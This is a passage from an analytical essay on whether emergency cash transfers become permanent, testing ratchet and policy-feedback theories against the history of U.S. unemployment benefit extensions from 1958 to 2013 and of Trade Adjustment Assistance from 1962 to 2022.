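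This is a reasonable objection to the tests, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a historian can nearly always find some precedent for a new law. Higgs suggested addressing this problem by searching the archives for who proposed a measure, who voted for it, and whether anyone at the time referred to the previous crisis. Much of that research program remained to be done.

The objection also matters less for cash benefits, which show up in the budget almost by definition. Higgs's explanation of why governments expand in a crisis suggests that cash should be unusually easy to cut. He argued that officials prefer commands to taxes because citizens can count a tax bill but can't easily see the burden of a draft or a price control. The cost of a cash benefit is published, though governments can obscure it for a while by borrowing or by charging it to an insurance fund, as the British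 Conservatives did with transitional benefit in the 1920s.

### How often programs end

Spending totals cannot show whether a particular program survived, so some researchers have counted endings instead. Kaufman's count of 27 endings among 421 federal agencies understates the risk of an agency ending, even within his sample. All 27 were among the agencies that existed in 1923 and made up about 15 percent of that group, or about 0.3 percent a year over fifty years. The agencies created later were in the sample because they still existed in 1973, so they could not have ended by then.

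Lewis counted each year of each agency's life as a separate observation, which gave him 6,550 agency-years for the agencies created between 1946 and 1997. With 251 endings, the average risk of ending was about 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's data. Some of the gap is probably because Kaufman included only agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

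Lewis argues that agencies are at greater risk after a change of power because opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation remain, and an election may give them another chance. The Eisenhower administration, for example, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community. Changes of power were common in Lewis's data. In 46 percent of agency-years, the president belonged to a different party from the one in office when the agency began, and in 23 percent a different party controlled the House.

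*After Enactment* (2010), a study of 2,059 federal programs by Howell, Berry and Barry Burden, found the same effect of partisan turnover. It separated programs that died from those that Congress merged or restructured, which matters because a merged program may keep paying the same people.

Emergency transfers end at a much higher rate than Patashnik's four to five percent a year. The American unemployment extensions of 1971 and 1991 each lasted less than three years. Programs that last two or three years on average have a yearly risk of ending of between a third and a half. Partisan turnover cannot explain much of this, since many of these programs expire before an election changes who is in power. The American child payments lapsed in December 2021 while the party that had created them still held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

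### How benefits create their own defenders

Because sunset dates end so many emergency programs, the most relevant theories explain how a program could win enough support to continue past its date. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the general idea that a program changes later politics, for example by giving its recipients a reason to organize.

Paul Pierson developed the idea in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), a study of the Reagan and Thatcher governments, which both cut the welfare state less than their leaders had hoped. Pierson argued that taking a benefit away is politically different from introducing one. The people who lose a benefit know what they have lost, while each taxpayer saves only a little and may not notice. Voters also tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians who want to cut therefore try to avoid blame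 by making the cuts hard to see, dividing the recipients or compensating some of them.

Benefits for the unemployed fared worse than Pierson's general argument would suggest. Thatcher's government abolished the earnings-related supplement to unemployment benefit in 1982, when British unemployment was near three million. The unemployed are poorly placed to defend their benefits because most hope to find work soon.

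A sunset date also changes the politics that Pierson described, because the benefit can end without anyone voting to cut it. Recipients may feel the loss just as sharply, but it is harder for them to know whom to punish when each side can blame the other.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) documents an especially strong case of policy feedback. In the 1950s older Americans were less active than younger adults in most forms of politics other than voting. As Social Security grew, they became the most active age group. Campbell attributed the change to the program, which gave older people enough income and free time to take part, a direct interest in what Congress did, and an identity that interest groups and parties could appeal to. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who depended most on the money and would ordinarily be among the least likely to take part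 in politics.

In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early, and older people protested in large numbers. Within about a week the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against penalizing early retirees unfairly.

Pensioners had several advantages that recipients of an emergency benefit usually lack. They drew the money for the rest of their lives, nearly everyone else expected to receive it one day, and Social Security had been paying monthly benefits for four decades before the 1981 fight. I do not think Campbell's findings show how long feedback takes to develop, but they give little reason to expect much of it within a year.

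### Policies that change what people need

In *Policy Persistence* (1999), Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris described another way a policy can persist. When a government introduces a policy, people make choices in order to benefit from it. Some of those choices are hard to undo, so people will fight harder to keep the policy than they would have fought to get it. This can happen even if recipients don't form an identity or join a group.

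An invented example shows how this works over two years. A worker earns $20,000 a year in a declining trade and could earn $30,000 elsewhere, but moving would cost $14,000. Without any help, moving is the better choice, since it leaves $46,000 over the two years against $40,000 for staying. Now suppose the government pays $5,000 a year to people who remain in the old trade:

| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
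|---|---|---|---|
| Move at once | $16,000 | $30,000 | $46,000 |
| Stay, and the subsidy lasts one year | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Stay, and the subsidy lasts both years | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Moving is still slightly better if the worker is sure that the subsidy will end after one year, but staying is better if the worker thinks the chance of renewal is more than one in five. By the second year, a worker who moved no longer cares what happens to the subsidy. One who stayed would lose $5,000 if it ended, and it is too late for a move to pay off within the period, so the subsidy has turned this worker into a supporter.

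Whether a program ends depends heavily on what workers expect. If people expect a renewal, they arrange their lives around the money, which makes renewal more likely because more of them would be badly hurt if it stopped. Few people do this if everyone believes the end date. Legislators who have already extended a program several times may therefore find it harder to end, because no one believes the date in the law anymore.

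This mechanism is weaker for flat cash payments than for a subsidy for staying in a trade. A family that receives $300 a month whatever it does has no particular reason to make a choice it cannot reverse. It might still sign a more expensive lease or cut back on paid work, and a payment that lasts for years gives it more time to do so.

### Predictions for a short-lived cash benefit

People often cite the ratchet as a reason to expect emergency benefits to become permanent. For a cash benefit that starts in a recession and runs for a year or two, most of the theories point the other way:

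| Theory | What has to happen for spending to last | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect (Peacock and Wiseman) | Voters get used to higher taxes | Lapse if the government borrowed the money. If it raised taxes, the revenue may stay and pay for something else |
| Slow adjustment (Bird) | Spending fails to fall back in the recovery | Lapse as the economy recovers |
| Deficit politics (Buchanan and Wagner) | Politicians avoid cuts even in a boom | Renewals that run past the end of the recession |
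| Ideological change (Higgs) | People come to see the payment as a normal job of government | Lapse, then a quicker or larger payment in the next crisis |
| Policy feedback (Pierson, Campbell) | Recipients stay long enough to organize | Lapse where people soon leave the rolls, renewal where they stay |
| Costly adaptation (Coate and Morris) | Recipients make choices that are expensive to undo | Lapse if people believe the end date |

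Several of these theories can explain the same lapse, so a benefit that ends on time does not show which is right. Renewals are more informative. Buchanan and Wagner would expect Congress to keep extending a benefit well into a recovery, when revenue is coming in and a cut would be unpopular. Bird's mechanism gives no reason to expect this. Coate and Morris would expect each extension to make the next more likely, so a series of ever shorter and less generous extensions would be evidence against their theory.

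Testing Higgs's version of the ratchet hypothesis requires looking beyond a single crisis, because it predicts how the government will respond to the next one. If he was right, a temporary benefit can end completely and still make a second one easier to pass. The United States is a good place to test this because Congress has extended unemployment benefits in most recessions since 1958.

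## American unemployment benefit extensions, 1958 to 2013

Congress passed eight temporary extensions between 1958 and 2008. Higgs would expect each one to make the next quicker or more generous, and eight extensions allow seven such comparisons. The details below come mainly from the Department of Labor's *Special Federal Extension and Supplemental Benefit Programs* and the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014).

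| Law | Months from start of recession to law | Paid benefits | Most extra weeks | Source of money | Later laws that extended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 10 | June 1958 to June 1959 | 13 | Interest-free loans to 17 states | 1 |
| 1961 | 11 | April 1961 to June 1962 | 13 | Temporary rise in the federal unemployment tax | 0 |
| 1971 | 24 | January 1972 to March 1973 | 13 | Federal unemployment tax | 1 |
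| 1974 | 13 | January 1975 to January 1978 | 26 | Federal unemployment tax, then general revenue from April 1977 | 3 |
| 1982 | 14 | September 1982 to June 1985 | 16 | General revenue | 5 |
| 1991 | 16 | November 1991 to April 1994 | 33 | Federal unemployment tax and general revenue at different times | 5 |
| 2002 | 12 | March 2002 to March 2004 | 26 | Federal unemployment tax | 2 |
| 2008 | 6 | July 2008 to December 2013 | 53 (63 in some states for three months of 2012) | Federal unemployment tax, then general revenue from February 2009 | 11 |

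Some of the later laws changed the number of weeks of benefits but not the end date. The end dates include phase-out periods, when people already on a program could finish their weeks but nobody new could join.

The table partly supports Higgs. The maximum duration of benefits, including regular and permanent extended benefits, rose from 39 weeks in 1958 to 99 weeks at the end of 2009. Congress also corrected earlier designs. The 1958 program offered states loans, which most declined, so Congress made the 1961 program mandatory in every state. But the growth was uneven. The 1982 program offered at most 16 weeks, ten fewer than the program before it, although unemployment was higher.

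### Thirteen months from recession to law

The average delay between the start of a recession and the law extending benefits was 13 months, and in five of the eight cases the recession had ended by then. One reason is that recessions are recognized late. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private organization that dates American recessions, often announces a recession at least three months after it starts. Unemployment also tends to keep rising after output recovers. The 1971 law took longest, partly because Congress had created a permanent program for the same purpose the year before.

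Political disputes added to the delay in 1991. In August President George H. W. Bush signed an extension but did not declare the budget emergency needed to release the money, so nobody received the extra benefits. He vetoed a second bill in October, and benefits began only after he signed a third in November.

Most of the laws also covered people who had already exhausted their benefits. The 2002 law, for example, covered claims that had run out since March 2001. These people could collect once the law passed, but had gone without benefits in the meantime.

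In each of the four recessions that began between 1981 and 2007, it took three to five months for the number of unemployed people to reach at least a million more than a year earlier. By the Congressional Research Service's dates, a program with a statistical trigger set at that level would have paid benefits 4 to 12 months sooner than the program Congress passed.

### Extended Benefits and its triggers

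Extended Benefits, the one permanent program to come out of the series, was supposed to solve this problem. Its triggers use two measures of unemployment. The total unemployment rate comes from a household survey and counts everyone who is out of work and looking. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of jobs covered by the insurance. It leaves out the self-employed, people looking for a first job, and people whose benefits have run out. In a long slump, the insured rate can therefore fall as people exhaust their benefits without finding work.

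Permanent law has one trigger that every state must use and two that states may add:

| Trigger | Required level | Look-back rule | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, mandatory | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate, optional | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate, optional | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 |
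| Total rate, same option | 8% | Same | 20 |

The original program was easier to start. A national trigger switched on benefits in every state when the insured rate stayed at 4.5 percent or more for three months. This happened twice, from February 1975 to July 1977 and from July 1980 to January 1981. An individual state needed an insured rate of only 4 percent, but also had to pass the 120 percent test. That test shut out states where unemployment was high but steady, so Congress suspended the state trigger requirements seven times between 1972 and 1976.

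In 1981 the Reagan administration's first budget law abolished the national trigger for Extended Benefits and raised the state trigger from 4 to 5 percent. It stopped counting people on Extended Benefits in the insured unemployment rate, which lowered the rate without any change in the number of people out of work. The law also required claimants to have worked at least 20 weeks in the period states use to set benefits. According to Lake, these restrictions confined the program to about half the states during the 1981–82 recession, the worst since the Depression. Congress passed the 1982 temporary program partly to offset the restrictions.

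The look-back rule was meant to separate a recession from chronic unemployment, as in Alaska, where the rate is always fairly high. The trouble is that a long recession starts to look chronic. Suppose a state's total unemployment rate has been 5 percent for years, then jumps to 9 percent and stays there:

| Year | Rate | Permanent two-year look-back | Three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Off | Off |
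| 2 | 9% | On, because 9 is more than 110% of 5 | On |
| 3 | 9% | On, because year 1 still counts | On |
| 4 | 9% | Off, because the rate would have to reach 9.9% | On, because year 1 still counts |
| 5 | 9% | Off | Off |

Benefits stop in year 4 even though nobody's chances of finding work have improved. A state would have to get worse to keep them.

Cost is another reason the program rarely switched on. Under permanent law, states pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, while the temporary programs have mostly been free to them. The 1991 program let governors turn off Extended Benefits so that their residents would qualify for the fully federal benefit instead. In 1992 Congress gave states the option of a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, but only nine had adopted it by January 2003.

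The 2002 program had an additional tier for high-unemployment states, with a similar look-back rule and a lower threshold of 4 percent. Congress expected the tier to reach more states than it did. In June 2002, with unemployment near 6 percent, only a handful of states qualified for either the tier or Extended Benefits, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Time to Fix the Federal Unemployment Benefits Program* (2002). By the following January, only Alaska, Oregon and Washington qualified for the tier.

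In 1994, an official advisory council recommended using a total unemployment rate of 6.5 percent as the trigger and dropping the look-back, which it said made benefits start too late and stop too early. Congress did not adopt the recommendation, but it later suspended the worst features temporarily. In February 2009 it took over the full cost of Extended Benefits, so states could adopt the optional trigger at no cost, and many did. In December 2010 it let states change their laws to use a three-year look-back.

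These changes delayed the problem by about a year. During 2012 most states failed even the three-year test. Hannah Shaw of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favors more generous benefits, wrote that benefits had ended not because conditions had improved but "because they have not significantly deteriorated in the past three years" (Common Dreams, 2012). The full federal funding and the longer look-back both expired at the end of 2013.

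### The 2008 program

President George W. Bush signed the eighth temporary program into law on June 30, 2008. It began with 13 weeks of benefits in every state. Congress then arranged the weeks in tiers, and a worker who finished one tier could move to the next if the state's unemployment rate was high enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)* (2014) lists the changes law by law.

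In November 2008 Congress raised the first tier to 20 weeks and added a second tier of 13 weeks for states with unemployment of 6 percent or more. The stimulus act of February 2009 extended the program to December and moved its cost from the unemployment tax to general revenue. It also added $25 a week to every unemployment check until 2010. A law in November 2009 expanded the program to four tiers worth up to 53 weeks. With 26 weeks of regular insurance and 20 of Extended Benefits, this brought the maximum to 99 weeks.

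Congress amended the Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC) program 11 times, and nine of those laws moved the end date, often after the program had lapsed. In 2010 it lapsed for 2 days in February and March, 11 days in April, 49 days in June and July, and 16 days in December, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *EUC History Lesson* (2014). It also lapsed for 3 days at the start of 2013. Congress restored the benefits retroactively each time, but by July 2010 some claimants had gone seven weeks without a check.

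Much of the argument over extensions was about cost. Most of the laws treated the benefits as emergency spending, which exempted them from the rule that Congress must offset new costs. Senator Jim Bunning of Kentucky objected to an extension in early 2010, saying he supported the programs and would vote for the bill if Congress paid for it. Congress did offset the cost in November 2009, when it extended a tax on employers to raise an estimated $2.6 billion for benefits costing $2.4 billion. In 2012 it used money from radio spectrum sales and higher pension contributions from federal workers.

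The December 2010 law gave the program its longest extension, about 13 months, as part of a larger tax bill. In December 2011 the Obama administration asked for another year and warned that without one, 5 million workers would lose benefits in 2012, according to the White House (2011). Congress provided less than two months. The law that followed in February 2012 kept the program going to the end of the year but cut it in stages. The table shows the maximum number of weeks in a state whose unemployment rate did not change:

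| State unemployment rate | November 2009 to May 2012 | June to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| 6.5% | 47 | 34 | 28 |
| 8.7% | 53 | 47 | 37 |
| 9.5% | 53 | 53 | 47 |

These figures leave out the brief period in 2012 when states without Extended Benefits could offer more. Unemployment was falling, so many states dropped to a lower row while the numbers in each row shrank, and most lost Extended Benefits in the same year. Some states also cut their regular benefits, which reduced the federal weeks too because they were a proportion of the regular ones.

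Congress renewed the program again in January 2013, for one year. That December, it left a further extension out of a budget deal between the Democratic Senate and the Republican House. About 1.3 million people lost their benefits at once (Pew Research Center, 2014), and the Hamilton Project (2013) expected another 3.6 million to lose them over the next 12 months. Unlike the 1991 and 2002 programs, this one had no phase-out, so people partway through a tier lost the rest of it. The program had lasted 66 months, helped over 24 million people and cost more than $260 billion.

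Early in 2014 senators introduced a bill to restore the benefits from January 1 to May 31. The Senate passed it in April, but the House never voted on it. The Republican majority on the Ways and Means Committee pointed out that in the summer of 2010 both chambers had passed extensions before the program lapsed, so states had kept checking eligibility and could pay the arrears quickly. In 2014 neither chamber had acted before the lapse, so states had stopped checking, and some said that restarting was not feasible. The majority had an obvious interest in this argument, but the administrative problem was real and got worse every week. A short lapse in a benefit is fairly easy to reverse, but after about three months the staff and claims needed to revive it are no longer in place.

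### Whether ending the benefits raised employment

In December 2013, supporters and opponents of renewing extended benefits made opposite predictions about jobs. Supporters argued that unemployed people spend their benefits quickly and that this spending keeps others in work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that continuing the program through 2014 would add 200,000 jobs, according to the Joint Economic Committee (2014). The president's economic advisers and the Labor Department put the loss from expiry at 240,000 jobs, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Labor Market Will Lose 310,000 Jobs in 2014* put it at 310,000. Opponents argued that long benefits discouraged people from taking jobs. Employment grew strongly in 2014 after the program expired, but this proves little by itself because the economy was recovering anyway.

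Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman gave opponents of the extensions their strongest evidence in *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment* (2015). Before the expiry, states had offered between 0 and 47 weeks of federal benefits, and all of them went to zero on the same day. The economists compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border, which should have similar local economies but lost different amounts of benefit. They estimated that the cut led to about 1.8 million more people in work in 2014, nearly a million of whom would otherwise have been outside the labor force. They argue that benefits affect more than how hard people search, because workers hold out for higher pay when unemployment is less painful, and employers then create fewer jobs.

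*Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment* (Christopher Boone, Arindrajit Dube, Lucas Goodman and Ethan Kaplan, 2021) also compared counties across state borders, but it covered the expansion of benefits as well as their expiry, and it found almost no effect on employment. Its most precise estimates rule out a fall in employment of more than about 0.3 percent of the adult population from the whole extension. The 1.8 million people in the earlier study are about 0.7 percent of adults, and that estimate is for ending only what remained of a program that Congress had already cut.

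The designs are so similar that the gap comes mostly from the data and the treatment of earlier trends. Hagedorn and his coauthors relied mainly on official county employment estimates, which the government builds partly from statewide figures. A county's estimate can therefore move because something changed elsewhere in its state, which is a serious problem for a study that compares two sides of a state line. Boone and colleagues used job counts from employers' payroll tax records. The states with the longest benefits had also suffered the worst slumps, so they may have been due for a faster recovery in 2014 whatever happened to benefits.

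In *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis used errors in state unemployment estimates instead of comparisons across borders. The tiers depended on the first estimates, which the government later revised. If two states both had true unemployment of 6.9 percent in 2013, but the first estimate for one was 7.1 percent, its workers got nine more weeks by mistake. The economists compared states that got extra weeks through such errors with states that did not. They concluded that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The rate had risen by about 5 points in the recession.

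Congress extends benefits because the economy is bad, so the effects of the benefits are hard to separate from those of the economy. Accidental extensions offer a good way to separate them, but most were small and short. Workers may barely respond to a few uncertain extra weeks and still respond to a promise of two years.

Missouri, which cut its regular benefits in April 2011, provides better evidence of a real effect. Federal extensions shrank in proportion, so new claimants lost 16 weeks in all. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas, in *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (2018), compared people who claimed just before and just after the change. Those with shorter benefits found work sooner. The state's unemployment rate also fell by about as much as their faster job-finding would predict, so they do not seem to have simply taken jobs from others.

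North Carolina attracted more attention but is harder to interpret. A state law passed in February 2013 cut weekly benefit amounts from July, which the federal program did not allow participating states to do. The state's unemployed therefore lost all federal weeks six months before everyone else. Supporters of the cut took the quick fall in unemployment that followed as proof that it worked, but some of the fall came from people leaving the labor force, and unemployment was also falling fast in neighboring South Carolina. North Carolina had also reduced the maximum length of regular benefits from 26 weeks to between 12 and 20, so even if policy caused the whole fall in unemployment, it would be impossible to say which of the three cuts was responsible.

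The expiry probably put some people back to work sooner, but its effect on total employment was probably small. Hagedorn and his coauthors' estimate is far from the others and depends on weaker data. Most of this research came too late to influence the decision. Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman had published an earlier paper in October 2013 attributing much of the persistent unemployment to extensions, but the other studies appeared years after Congress let the program expire.

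### What the programs had in common when they ended

Every temporary program in the table lapsed. Even the parts of the 2008 program that fixed known faults in Extended Benefits ended with it. The only permanent changes were to the triggers, such as the total-rate option in the 1992 law.

The claim that Congress paid more attention to the headline unemployment rate than to long-term unemployment is harder to test. The programs serve the long-term unemployed, people out of work for 27 weeks or more. The long-term figures below are shares of the labor force from Eulerpool's *United States Long Term Unemployment Rate*. Dividing them by the long-term share of the unemployed in the Economic Policy Institute's *March Jobs Report Shows Labor Market Still Requires Federal Jobless Aid* (2014) gives the total unemployment rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

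| Program | Total rate, first month | Total rate, last month | Long-term rate, first month | Long-term rate, last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 1961 | 6.7% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1974 | 8.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 1982 | 10.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 1991 | 7.1% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 2002 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
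| 2008 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

In four of the last five programs, long-term unemployment was higher at the end than at the beginning. The total rate was higher at the end only for the 2008 program, which started before unemployment had peaked at about 10 percent. When the programs ended, the total rate was always between roughly 5 and 7 percent, while the long-term rate varied from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. In an October 2012 statement carried by Common Dreams (2012), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities observed that no earlier program had expired before unemployment fell to 7.2 percent or lower. The 2013 expiry fit that pattern, but long-term unemployment was unusually high, at nearly twice the rate when the 1991 and 2002 programs ended.

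This evidence is weaker than it looks. Long-term unemployment lags behind the total, so it is usually low when a program starts. It also falls further from its peak than the total rate does, in proportion, and one could argue that Congress was waiting for that. It is more useful to look at pairs of decisions within the same program:

| Month | Decision | Total rate | Long-term rate |
|---|---|---|---|
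| March 1993 | Renewed, with up to 26 weeks | 7.0% | 1.40% |
| November 1993 | Renewed, with up to 13 weeks | 6.6% | 1.39% |
| May 2003 | Renewed | 6.1% | 1.32% |
| December 2003 | Not renewed | 5.7% | 1.32% |
| January 2013 | Renewed | 7.9% | 3.01% |
| December 2013 | Not renewed | 6.6% | 2.49% |

In 1993 and 2003, the long-term rate hardly changed between the two decisions, while the total rate fell by about 0.4 points. Congress halved the benefit in one case and ended it in the other. The March 1993 law also automatically cut the number of weeks of benefits once the national total rate stayed below 7 percent for two months. The 2013 pair doesn't show which rate mattered more, because both fell by about a sixth. The claim holds fairly well for the 1991 and 2002 programs, and the earlier programs do not contradict it.

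Party control explains less. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress when the 1991 program closed to new claims in February 1994, Republicans held all three in December 2003, and control was split in 2013.

Congress was still renewing the 2008 program three and a half years after the recession ended in June 2009, as Buchanan and Wagner would expect. Coate and Morris's theory implies that repeated renewals should make a program harder to end, but Congress ended this one after 11 amendments, having first reduced the number of weeks of benefits it provided.

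One of the longest-lasting results of the extensions was a temporary surtax of 0.2 percent, which Congress added to the federal unemployment tax in the 1970s to repay money that the Treasury had advanced for extended benefits. It cost employers at most $14 a year per worker, and Congress kept extending it, including in the benefit laws of 1982, 1991 and 2009. The surtax outlasted four of the temporary programs before it expired in June 2011.

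## Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022

Congress designed the temporary extensions for recessions, when many unemployed people can expect work to return. Workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition had a separate program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which ran from 1962 to 2022. Congress created it to win support for lower tariffs, so it wasn't strictly an emergency transfer. But it was the longest-running American program for people displaced by a structural change, and for most of that time it had an end date that Congress kept moving.

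The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from organized labor. In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed it to a government commission on trade, which rejected it 16 to 1, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). John F. Kennedy took up the idea as a senator, and as president he included it in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which gave him new power to cut tariffs. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, told senators the program was "indispensable to our support" for the bill.

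### Who qualified and what they received

Workers qualified as a group. The laid-off workers, or their union, employer or state workforce agency, filed a petition with the Department of Labor. Investigators then decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, either because competing imports had increased or because the employer had moved the work abroad. Workers at a supplier could also qualify. Once the department certified the group, each member claimed benefits through a state agency.

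The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes four main benefits in the program's last years. The government paid for training. Workers in training who had used up their unemployment insurance kept receiving the same weekly amount, for up to 130 weeks in all. A tax credit covered 72.5 percent of their health insurance premiums. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead claim wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $38,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

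In fiscal year 2021, about half of participants received training and 11 percent received wage insurance.

### From no approvals to nearly 700,000

For more than six years after 1962, the Tariff Commission, which ruled on petitions at the time, approved none of the 26 applications it received. After it began to read the law less strictly, it certified the first workers in November 1969, but by early 1975 it had approved only about 54,000.

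In 1974 Congress loosened the test, moved the decision to the Department of Labor and set a 60-day deadline for it. It also raised the weekly allowance to 70 percent of a worker's previous wage, up to the average manufacturing wage. The department certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. These figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a study by a research office that then served Congress:

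| Fiscal year | Share certified | Workers certified (thousands) | Workers applying (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to March 1975 | 44% | 54 | 121 |
| 1976 | 66% | 144 | 220 |
| 1980 | 81% | 685 | 841 |
| 1981 | 14% | 51 | 355 |
| 1982 | 12% | 19 | 158 |
| 1986 | 55% | 93 | 168 |

Auto workers made up most of the 1980 total. Spending rose from about $260 million in 1979 to $1.6 billion in 1980, and much of it went to people who had not permanently lost their jobs. Surveys from the late 1970s found that two-thirds of recipients went back to their old employer. The first payment typically came 14 to 16 months after the layoff, when most recipients were already working again. Only 4 percent of certified workers entered training.

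These findings made the program easy for the Reagan administration to attack. In 1981 Congress cut the allowance to the amount of the worker's unemployment check and delayed it until unemployment insurance ran out. The test for eligibility stayed the same, yet the share of workers certified fell from 81 percent to 14 percent in a year. Department officials began rejecting borderline petitions they would once have approved, and for a time an assistant secretary personally reviewed every petition covering 50 or more workers. Many workers also seem to have stopped applying because they thought the program had closed.

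The next large expansion came in the 2009 stimulus act, which made service workers eligible for the first time and let people in training draw income support for up to two and a half years. The program certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

### A program traded for votes

The 1962 law had no end date, but the 1974 law gave the program one, and Congress extended its legal authority at least 15 times between 1981 and 2015. Most of the important changes came when a president wanted Congress to agree to something on trade:

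| Year | What the president wanted | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Power to cut tariffs | Congress created it |
| 1974 | "Fast-track" authority, which obliges Congress to vote on trade deals without amending them | Looser test and higher benefits |
| 1993 | The North American Free Trade Agreement | Added a program for job losses linked to Mexico and Canada |
| 2002 | Renewal of fast-track authority | Five-year extension, with the health credit and wider eligibility |
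| 2011 | Trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea | Extension that kept much of the 2009 expansion |
| 2015 | Renewal of fast-track authority | Extension to 2021, then one year on reduced terms |

Bargaining over trade deals doesn't fully explain why the program lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* points out that two of the longest extensions came in budget laws, at much reduced cost, and that the 2009 expansion had no trade deal attached. Members of both parties also accepted that the government owed something to people hurt by its own policy. When the program's authority lapsed from December 1985 to the spring of 1986, Congress kept funding it and the Labor Department kept certifying workers.

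The recipients had little to do with the program's survival. Many were back at work before their first check arrived, and the rest had lost the workplaces through which they might have organized. The unions that spoke for them cared more about stopping imports. By 1973 AFL-CIO president George Meany was calling the program "burial insurance," and the federation opposed it for a time. In 1981, protests by older Americans quickly forced the Senate to defend early retirees, but Congress cut $2.6 billion from trade assistance.

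In June 2015, many House Democrats, usually defenders of Trade Adjustment Assistance, voted against it to try to stop a trade deal. They opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which President Obama was negotiating, and the House had to pass both the assistance and fast-track authority to send the package to him. Nancy Pelosi, their leader, said she was prepared to vote against the assistance if that would slow down fast track (The Intercept (2015)). The House defeated the assistance by 302 to 126, and 144 of the votes against came from Democrats, according to MPR News' *MN House delegation divided on trade vote* (2015). Congress passed both measures later that month.

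The assistance somewhat reduced opposition to trade. Yotam Margalit, cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, found that in 2004 the incumbent party lost more votes over jobs lost to foreign competition in places where the Labor Department had turned down more of the workers who applied for assistance. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful petitions later made fewer requests for tariffs. These studies suggest modest effects, and the places they compare may differ in other ways. Still, they help explain why politicians who favored trade deals were willing to fund the program.

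### The lapse of 2022

The bargain stopped working once presidents no longer needed votes for new trade agreements. The Trans-Pacific Partnership divided both parties, and Donald Trump turned policy toward tariffs in his first term. Fast-track authority expired in July 2021. On the same day, the program shrank as the 2015 law required. Service workers lost eligibility, as did most workers whose jobs had moved to a country without an American free trade agreement, such as China. The House passed bills containing an extension in November 2021 and February 2022, but no extension became law. From July 1, 2022, the department could not certify anyone new. Unemployment was below 4 percent, so Congress faced little pressure from the labor market to act.

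Congress had let the program lapse before, in 1985, 2001 and 2007, and had revived it within 14 months each time. The current lapse has lasted more than four years. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering about 192,000 workers were undecided, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). Petitioners supplied the worker estimate, and investigators would presumably have denied some of the petitions. The lapse also excluded workers in already certified groups who still had their jobs on the program's last day, including about 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee.

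In March 2026 Representative Linda Sánchez introduced a bill to renew the program for seven years, with the support of the AFL-CIO and several large unions. All 29 of its sponsors are Democrats, and it has not left committee (LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026)).

The program survives only as a right to training, which never expires, for workers certified and laid off before the deadline. Each state must keep the program running, even if nobody uses it, or its employers lose a federal tax credit. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the Department of Labor requests $28.8 million, most of it to maintain staff and offices. The comparable figure for fiscal year 2022 was $509 million. The program will disappear as the people entitled to it retire.

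### Whether the help worked

Mathematica, a research company, compared workers who began receiving assistance in 1976 with people on ordinary unemployment insurance, and concluded that the program's services had done little to reduce the recipients' losses. Its study of recipients from the late 1980s found that training had no substantial effect on earnings in the first three years. Its third evaluation, published in 2012, followed workers for four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group but had not made up for the pay they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at about $53,800 per participant.

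Four years is a short time to judge a program that could keep people in classrooms for two years, and the study period included the Great Recession. The comparison is also difficult because people who lose a long-held factory job to imports may have worse prospects than other unemployed people in ways the data do not record.

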